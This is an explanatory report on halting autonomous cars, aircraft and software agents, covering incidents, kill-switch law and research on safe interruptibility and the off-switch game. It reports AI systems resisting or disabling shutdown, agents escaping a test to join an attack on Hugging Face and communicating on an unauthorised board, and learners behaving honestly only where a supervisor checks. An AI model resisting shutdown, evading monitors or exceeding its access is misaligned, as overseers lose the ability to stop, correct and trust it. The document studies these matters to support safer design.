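Suppose a driverless car's perception software fails in the middle lane of a motorway and the car brakes to a halt. A driver behind it, travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². She travels 45 metres before braking and another 75 metres while braking, so she needs 120 metres to stop. If she notices the stationary car when it is 80 metres ahead, she hits it at about 79 km/h. Cutting the car's power could be worse, because the car might also lose its hazard lights and power steering.

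An aircraft cannot stop in flight. If a camera-based runway detector fails during the approach, the pilot or autopilot can break off the landing, climb and come back using other instruments. The aircraft reaches a safe state only when it is on the ground and clear of the runway, and its fuel limits how long it can take to get there.

Stopping a software agent may leave its work half done. Suppose an agent correcting a company's accounts subtracts $500 from one account, and someone stops it before it adds the money to another. The $500 is now missing from the books. Databases can prevent this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a transaction usually covers a single database. If the second account is in another company's system, the two sets of records may disagree until someone notices. An unfinished transaction can also lock records that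 other people need.

Operators therefore need several responses between doing nothing and switching off:

| Response | Car on a motorway | Aircraft on approach | Agent changing a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower the speed and leave a longer gap | Slow down, but stay fast enough to fly | Make fewer changes per minute |
| Restrict | Stop overtaking | Stop using the camera for guidance | Allow reading but no writing |
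| Hand over | Let a fallback controller drive | Let the pilot or another system fly | Let a person or an older program take over |
| Suspend | Stop on the shoulder | Circle while the fuel lasts | Finish or undo the current transaction, then wait |
| Shut down | Switch off once parked | Switch off once parked | End the program and remove its access |

The later responses are more drastic, but they are safe only if the system has reached a suitable point. The agent can usually reach one within seconds, while the aircraft may need half an hour.

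### The minimal risk condition

The SAE standard J3016 describes the minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The standard allows the car to stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane before stopping, or drive itself back to a depot.

Stopping in the lane requires the least of a damaged car, only working brakes and some way of holding its course for a few seconds. This may be good enough on a quiet street at 20 mph, but on a motorway it puts the passengers and everyone behind them at risk of a high-speed crash.

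Pulling over removes most of that danger but requires much more of the car. If each lane change takes five seconds, a car travelling at 25 m/s that is three lane changes from the shoulder covers 375 metres to reach it. The car needs steering and a view to the side and rear throughout, and the shoulder must be free. Ferreira and Fallahi point out that a car's hardware should therefore depend on what it must still be able to do after a fault. They cite Lee and colleagues, who found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops both affect safety.

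A car can also ask a person for help. In remote assistance, as J3016 uses the term, the person gives information or advice and the car continues to drive itself. This can help when the car's software cannot interpret a situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Remote assistance needs a working connection and someone free to answer, so the car must also be able to wait safely. The person can also be wrong, as in the school bus incident in Austin.

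### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

In the recall report it filed with NHTSA that November, Cruise said the car moved the second time because its software had classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise's lawyers. It found that one camera showed the woman's lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not track them. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without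 checking.

Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. But this car was already stationary, and moving it was safe only if nobody was underneath. The car was not tracking a pedestrian, but that did not establish that nobody was there, especially just after it had hit something. A safer rule would keep the car still after a collision until a person or a suitable sensor has confirmed that the space around and beneath it is clear. Cars would then sometimes block a lane after a minor collision, but that is much less harmful than moving a car with someone underneath.

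Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still in such cases. Its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Anyone who investigates a stop needs a record of what led up to it and what the system did afterwards.

### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

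Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo says the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

Suppose a company's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute from its cars and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 50, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. The waiting cars also obstruct others, which may then need help too. A company that sets its staffing by the average day assumes that its cars get into difficulty independently, but in a power cut they all meet the same problem at once.

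Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noticed in the images that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival might release a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting. The centre suggests that companies may have to manage the fleet as one system and decide which cars to free first.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves, according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. It also announced changes to its emergency procedures and a software update that would let the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". The update should reduce the number of requests, but it removes a human check from some crossings. Developers could keep the check and limit the damage from a backlog by giving each request a deadline. A car that received no answer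 within, say, 20 seconds would park at the nearest free kerb if it could get there safely.

Standing still was right for the Cruise car but wrong for many of the Waymo cars, so a stopping rule has to account for why the car stopped and what is around it.

### Halting a software agent

The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. Turner reports that the agency warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Operators may also have to restrict network access quickly and cut the connection between the agent and the computers that run its model.

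Similarly, Gulf News says that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. At 14:00, the agent instructs the bank to transfer $48,000 to an account number that a fraudster has put on an invoice. The bank will make the transfer at 16:00. An employee spots the mistake at 14:05 and ends the agent's process.

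| Step | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | This copy of the agent makes no more tool calls | Another program restarts the agent |
| Cut network and model access | A restarted copy cannot reach the bank or get new text from the model | An agent on another machine uses the same credentials |
| Revoke credentials and sessions | The bank refuses new instructions from the agent's account | The bank carries out the instruction it accepted at 14:00 |
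| Remove scheduled jobs and queued tasks | Nothing starts the agent again when access returns | The bank still pays at 16:00 |
| Cancel the transfer with the bank | The $48,000 stays where it is | The false account number remains in the supplier's record |

The last row matters because an employee who pays the next invoice by hand would send that money to the fraudster too. The table also shows that someone should ring the bank at 14:05, while a colleague shuts down the agent, rather than taking the steps in the order listed.

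Server software often restarts a program that has ended unexpectedly, and it may treat a deliberate stop as a crash. The operator can prevent the restart with a setting that marks the agent as disabled and that every launching program must check. The agent should not be able to change this setting. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, some agents can also create further agents for parts of a task, so the operator needs a list of those and must stop them as well.

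The operator can easily cut off a model that the agent reaches over the internet, by blocking the connection or revoking the API key. If the model runs locally, as it does at the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the operator has to be able to stop the model as well as the agent.

Besides passwords, the NCSC's list of credentials, as Infosecurity Magazine gives it, includes the keys that programs use to identify themselves, permissions that a user has granted to an application, and sessions that are already logged in. Some services let an open session continue after its password has changed, so the operator has to end the sessions separately. Credentials that expire by themselves provide a backup. If they last 15 minutes and the agent cannot renew them, a forgotten copy loses its access within that time. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim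 Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends such a "ticking clock" so that agents do not run indefinitely.

An operator can revoke only the credentials it controls. For example, OpenAI could not have revoked the Hugging Face credentials that its agents obtained in the July 2026 attack.

Commercial products now combine several of these steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then block the agent's credentials. The company says that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, a claim that buyers should test. Being able to choose how much to stop is useful in any case, because operators will hesitate to intervene if their only option is to shut everything down.

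### Undoing what the agent has done

To find out what an agent did, the operator needs records that the agent could not alter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise denying agents write access to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. The operator should also check the records of the systems that received the agent's requests. In the payment example, the bank's list of instructions is better evidence than the agent's own summary.

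Each action then needs its own remedy. The company can restore a database record from a backup and cancel a pending transfer. If the transfer has gone through, it can only ask for the money back. The effects of Anthropic's incident with the PyPI package are harder to undo, because ending the test run would not have removed the package from the public repository, and removing it would not have cleaned the 15 systems that had already run it.

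The joint guidance therefore recommends classifying an agent's actions in advance by their likely impact and whether anyone can reverse them. High-impact actions should wait for a person's approval, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions those are. The guidance also recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. Restoring an earlier version helps with future actions but does not undo the faulty version's transfers and deletions.

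Restarting too early can cause new harm. An agent that stopped after sending a payment but before recording it may send the same payment again. Payment systems can guard against this by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring a second instruction with the same number. Gulf News also advises staff to check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before a restart, and advises companies to decide in advance who may approve a restart. The people who know how to disconnect a system often don't know what an interruption would affect.

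### Drills and evidence that activity has ended

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations give an agent no access to their systems until it passes a "stand-down drill". In the drill, the organisation tells the agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system.

An operator can test stopping an agent in two ways. The operator can ask the agent to stop and see whether it does, or use outside controls to stop it while it keeps working as hard as it can. The second test matters more because a safe stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Agents can also behave differently when they are being evaluated, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, and training may give a system an incentive to avoid being stopped.

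A drill for the payment agent could use a copy of the company's systems and a simulated bank. The staff on duty should not know when it will happen. At a random moment, ideally between two related changes, the organiser triggers an alarm. The measurements that follow include

- the time from the alarm to the last request that any other system received,
- the result of trying each of the agent's credentials and sessions from another machine,
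- the number of instructions still waiting in queues,
- whether every half-finished change has been completed or undone.

Observation after a stop has to last longer than the longest delay in the system. If a scheduled job starts the agent every night at 2 a.m., an hour without activity in the afternoon says very little about whether the agent has stopped. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem has ended while connected services are still working through earlier instructions. Good evidence that the agent has stopped comes from several independent places, such as the network proxy, the computers running the model and the systems the agent used, so that one missing log does not hide continued activity.

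Drills with a single agent can miss failures that arise between agents. Suppose agent A has assigned agent B ten payments to prepare, and agent C is waiting for the result. The operator stops A. B carries on because nobody has stopped it, and after five minutes C treats A as crashed and starts a new copy. Although all three behave as designed, the work continues after the stop. The organisation should therefore run drills in which it stops one agent, a whole team, or every agent at once, and others in which the agents' usual message channel has failed.

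The number of agents to be stopped also matters. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A method that stopped 98% of 1,200 agents would leave 24 running. A drill should count the agents that are still active, because the average stopping time can look excellent even if a few agents never stop.

According to Turner, the NCSC also suggests that organisations begin with experiments during office hours and allow agents to run at night or at weekends only once the controls have proved effective. It further suggests labelling agents' outgoing traffic so that outsiders can tell whose agents they are. With such a label, Hugging Face would have known whom to contact in July, although an agent that escapes its environment may also be able to send traffic without the label.

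### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Cutting the power would not meet this requirement if the sudden loss of the system were dangerous. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, while cars and aircraft come mostly under their own approval laws.

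The duty will apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it from August 2026.

The Act has different rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. Article 55 requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot points out that Article 55 doesn't mention a stop button. However, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

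The United States has no federal shutdown rule. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover an AI system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company behind it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year.

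Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rules, DHS would have to consider a graduated scheme:

1. Slow the system down, or reduce users' access or its computing power.
2. Disable or restrict one of its capabilities.
3. Suspend it.
4. Shut it down.
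5. Move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The fifth measure belongs with the others because it reduces the harm that suspension or shutdown does to users. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would have to consider the graduated scheme but would not have to adopt it, so the final rules could be simpler.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. If DHS determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records,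 notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's data.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could not profitably ignore an order. Other violations carry a maximum of $2 million a day.

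The bill might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that covered incidents must occur outside structured testing and involve systems available to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that such a test ends when the agents escape. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and the argument doesn't address the fact that the model was unreleased. Congress could cover such incidents by extending the bill to internal systems and any test that affects outsiders.

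In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it didn't pass by then, its supporters would have to introduce it again. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which of several AI proposals could become law. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike an emergency order under Lieu's bill, that power could be used before an incident.

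### The dispute over shutdown powers

Supporters of a government kill switch argue that the government should not have to work out its authority during an emergency. Lieu says the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Some opponents of a general slowdown also support the power. At an event on 8 October, the Republican Brett Guthrie rejected a moratorium on AI development but supported a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Another argument is that a company may wait too long to shut down its own product, because it bears the full cost of doing so while outsiders may bear most of the harm if the product keeps running.

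Critics answer that a shutdown could do more damage than the incident. IT Brew notes that critical services may rely on the model. The TechRadar article argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that stopping all of them because of one agent would halt the business. It argues for revoking that agent's access to one system instead. This is a strong argument against a switch that stops everything, but a much weaker one against a law that allows proportionate measures. Even so, moving to a backup works only if the hospital or bank has one, and the bill places its duties on AI companies, not their customers.

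The article also claims that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents, which it attributes to poor configuration and monitoring. That may be true of the first unauthorised action, but an order could still have limited what followed if someone had noticed in time. In July, Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack, so a government order based on OpenAI's report would have come too late to stop the attack.

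Another dispute, raised by IT Brew, is whether the AI company or its customer should decide to stop a model that is part of the customer's software. The AI company can see a suspicious pattern across many customers but may not know that one of them uses the model to schedule hospital operations, while that customer sees only its own agents. They could agree in advance that either may pause an agent and that both must approve a restart. Under H.R. 9917, DHS could overrule them. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. Keeping the order in force would prevent a company from delaying a necessary stop, but a mistaken order could interrupt a service for most of a week before a court reviewed it.

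A developer can switch off only the copies it controls. The British government used this argument when it rejected a kill-switch amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar, the government argued that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop anyone from building or misusing them elsewhere. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared a universal AI switch to shutting down the internet globally.

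The objection is decisive for models whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them even if ordered to. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the objection applies only if someone steals the files or the model copies them elsewhere. H.R. 9917 counts a system's unauthorised access to its own files as a loss of control. It would also require DHS to consider how companies distribute their models when updating the bill's definitions. But DHS could not stop a copy in another country.

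The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more far-reaching approach in 2024, according to Axios. Advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence, so withholding the licence would stop any copy of a system that depended on them. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the technology into every chip. The scheme would also make the dispute over authority harder to settle, since whoever issued the licences could switch off harmless systems as well as dangerous ones.

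## How interruptions change what a system learns

If a system is still learning while people use it, repeatedly interrupting it can change its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers give a system a numerical reward for its results, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. An interruption usually changes the reward the system receives. The system may therefore learn to avoid interruptions, to cause them when continuing would lower its reward, or to rely on them to correct its mistakes.

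*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to its owner. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, these interruptions lower the average reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes, even though the owner chose the rewards correctly and had good reason to interrupt.

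### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong begin by changing the form of the interruption. Instead of picking the robot up, the operator sends a signal that makes it follow a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as driving back inside. In state s at time t, the robot takes action a with probability

θ_t I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a|s).

Here π is the policy the robot is learning and π_INT is the one the operator imposes. I(s) is the probability that the robot should be interrupted in situation s, and θ_t is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

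A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy π still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. For any I and any π_INT, there must be some sequence of θ_t rising towards 1 for which this holds. The robot still obeys the signal, but the interruptions don't permanently change what it does the rest of the time.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that store a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. This value estimates the total future reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. After an action that earns r and leads to state s′, both algorithms move the stored value a fraction α of the way towards a target:

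Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the robot takes next, even if the operator imposed it.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which earns nothing. Carrying a box is worth 1 and driving back empty is worth 0. If each trip counts separately and γ is 1, the targets for going outside are as follows:

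| Weather | Next action | Q-learning target | Sarsa target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Carry a box | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | Drive back (imposed) | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.5 |

Sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot learns to go outside if it is trained with Q-learning and to stay indoors if it is trained with Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by changing one term. Their Safe Sarsa draws a′ from the robot's own policy even when the operator has imposed another action, so the target in the rain is also 1.

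The proof for both algorithms requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state forever, while its share of random actions shrinks to zero. Constant interruptions would prevent this, so some interruptions must fail during learning. One schedule that works sets the share of random actions at c/log t and θ_t, the chance that an interruption takes effect, at 1 − c′/log t, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still have no effect after a million steps, which is unacceptable for an emergency stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) note in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such slow schedules cover the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster rise in θ_t may be enough in practice. Developers can also avoid the problem by adding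 the stop signal after training is finished.

Ignoring interruptions has a drawback when people schedule them. If an operator stops a robot every night at 2 a.m., the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a learner that expects no interruptions has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch gridworld

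*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory in a simulated warehouse made of square cells. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. To get there, it must cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. An interrupted episode scores about −100, so the agent gets a higher average score by pressing the button.

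A2C, an algorithm that adjusts its policy directly towards whatever earned more reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after a small change to the program made it learn from the action the agent carried out instead of the one it had proposed. Without such a change, a learner attributes the result of the imposed action to the action it proposed.

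*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) repeats the test with other algorithms and adds a task with a supervisor, in which the agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one. In the simulated job, the agent gets 0 points for working honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In the real job, it gets 2 points for working honestly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before a real job, the supervisor checks whether the agent would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3 points.

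| Algorithm | Job chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Usual score | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 | No |
| Safe Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 | No |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 3 | Yes |

Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward. They found the best-scoring behaviour, which was to act honestly only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning and Safe Sarsa despite their low scores, because the algorithms' failed attempts reveal the flaw to the supervisor. But both algorithms also did badly in a test of self-damage. Their agents drank whisky that made their later moves partly random, because the algorithms ignored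 that change to the agents' actions too.

### Several learners on one road

A system can also learn from interruptions of other systems. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob behind him. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. When Adam later needs to brake for snow, he can't do so safely.

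Bob never interrupted his own car, so giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm may not be enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues require instead that the probability of interruption not affect how any car updates its values from a given state and action. Q-learning meets this requirement if every car observes the actions of all the others and exploration continues. It doesn't if each car sees only its own actions, because Bob's car then mistakes the effects of Adam's braking for a property of the road. They solve this by telling every car when any car has been interrupted, so that all the cars can leave those steps out of their training.

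### Biased records

Leaving out interrupted steps is safe only under certain conditions. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof allows interruptions to depend on the current state and action, but not on the outcome. If a supervisor steps in only after seeing that something is going wrong, deleting those steps makes the bad outcome look rarer than it is, or even impossible.

Suppose test cars take an icy bend 1,000 times and skid 100 times. The safety driver takes over in 90 of the skids and prevents an accident, and in the other ten the car leaves the road.

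| Treatment of the 90 takeovers | Apparent accident rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe trips | 10/1,000 = 1.0% |
| Delete them | 10/910 = 1.1% |
| Count them as accidents | 100/1,000 = 10% |

The rate without a safety driver is between 1% and 10%, and the records alone aren't enough to narrow that range. Evaluators can narrow it by simulating how each skid would have continued without the takeover, if their model of the car on ice is good enough. A new model trained on the same records will wrongly learn that the software's steering command was a good one if the records pair that command with the safe result of the driver's correction.

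### Dependence on a safety filter

A filter that corrects dangerous actions during training also keeps the system from learning their consequences. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 10 for a shortcut beside a steep drop and 8 for a longer route. Without the filter, it would drive over the edge on one shortcut trip in five and receive −100, so the shortcut's average reward would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. With the filter correcting its steering, the shortcut always earns 10, so the robot learns to take it.

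Q-learning does not remove this problem. If the filter blocks a dangerous action every time, the learner never observes the result, which violates the proof's condition that it must try every action. In Langlois and Everitt's task, the Q-learning agent was still attempting to exploit the flaw after ten million training steps, and would have succeeded as soon as someone removed the supervisor.

Developers can subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for every correction. In the example, any penalty above 10 makes the longer route the better choice. But with the penalty, the robot also earns more reward if it evades the filter. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. A fixed rule that the agent cannot influence is harder to evade. Developers should also measure how much the robot depends on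 the filter by switching the filter off in simulation, as Phan and colleagues did with their rover's fallback controller.

An override can make a system fail even after training has ended. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying among ten other aircraft. Because the drone sees only part of the traffic at any moment, its network keeps a memory of past observations. They ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, with and without overrides. In one comparison, a single two-second override turned success into failure in 48% of the pairs, while four half-second overrides did so in about 30%. These figures overstate the net harm because they leave out flights that failed only without the override.

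Part of the damage came from the drone's memory. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one, without changing the drone's position, later collisions rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after the override made matters worse, since it erased useful information about the traffic. Telling the network which of its recent actions had been imposed helped. The best network with this information had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard one. During training, this network got no credit or blame for actions it had proposed but the drone had not carried out. The overridden steps stayed in the training data, which avoids the bias that deleting them would cause.

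### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility treats a stop as irrelevant to the task. This works for the robot in the rain, but people also stop a system because its plan is bad, and then the stop is useful evidence. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building systems that let their creators correct mistakes in them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. A robot with almost any goal does worse at it once someone has switched it off. As their co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They quote him in reply to the view, which some people argue for, that a machine will not resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

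In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and defer to the person, who either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Choice | Expected value |
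|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to a judge who errs with probability e | 0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e |

Deferring is better than acting if 6 − 10e is more than 2, so the person's error rate, e, must be below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, deferring would be better only if the person erred less than 5% of the time. If it were certain, any chance of human error would be a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing human control can be appropriate, since a car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off.

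As the robot learns what people want, it has less reason to defer to them. If its confidence is justified, a person is better off when it overrules their less reliable judgment. The danger is that a robot will wrongly think it is right 99% of the time and bypass a person who is right 95% of the time. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

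Another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, is that the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could disable the switch, run a perfect test of whether the action is good, and only then decide, this would be worth 6, compared with 5 for deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time. A robot with a better source of information than its supervisor would therefore have a reason to avoid supervision.

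The result also depends on how people make mistakes. The example uses a fixed error rate, but in the paper's own model people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates their preferences, and the robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. Otherwise, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may still disable it.

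More fundamentally, the game assumes a robot that already aims at the person's good and treats a shutdown as evidence about what that good is. A system trained on a fixed reward may do neither. The game is therefore better as an argument for building systems with well-founded uncertainty than as a prediction of how existing systems will behave.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Testers often design situations to provoke this behaviour, so the results do not show how often it would occur in ordinary use. They also do not show that a model could defeat a stopping mechanism it has no access to.

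The tests also don't establish why a model interferes with shutdown. It might do so because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, because it misread which instruction had priority, or because it treated the situation as fictional. Testers can separate some of these explanations by changing one condition at a time, such as letting the model finish the task before the shutdown. If the interference then stops, the unfinished task was probably part of the cause. A model's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

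## Searching for edge cases before deployment

Testing before release gives engineers time that they don't have on the road. They can stop the simulation, find the cause of a failure and change the system before anyone gets hurt. But first they have to find the dangerous cases. Some are rare, such as a pickup being towed backwards. Some are common but hard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. Others are rare combinations of familiar things, such as a low sun, a wet road and a cyclist, which a car may never have encountered together.

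Driving more miles at random is a slow way to find edge cases. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well, even though roundabouts are not rare.

### Combining ordinary factors

Suppose testers describe a scene by ten factors, such as weather, light and road type, and each factor has five values. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, reports that simulating one trip down a runway took about three minutes. At that pace, running every combination one after another would take almost 56 years.

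Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors occur together in at least one test. If each factor has five values, any two factors have 25 pairs, so at least 25 tests are necessary. Ten factors need somewhat more, because 25 tests can cover all the pairs for at most six factors. At three minutes per test, even 50 tests would take two and a half hours.

The smaller set of tests can miss a failure that needs three particular values together, such as fog, darkness and roadworks. Ten factors have 15,000 triples of values, and one test covers 120 of them. Fifty tests therefore cover at most 40% of the triples, and covering them all takes at least 125 tests.

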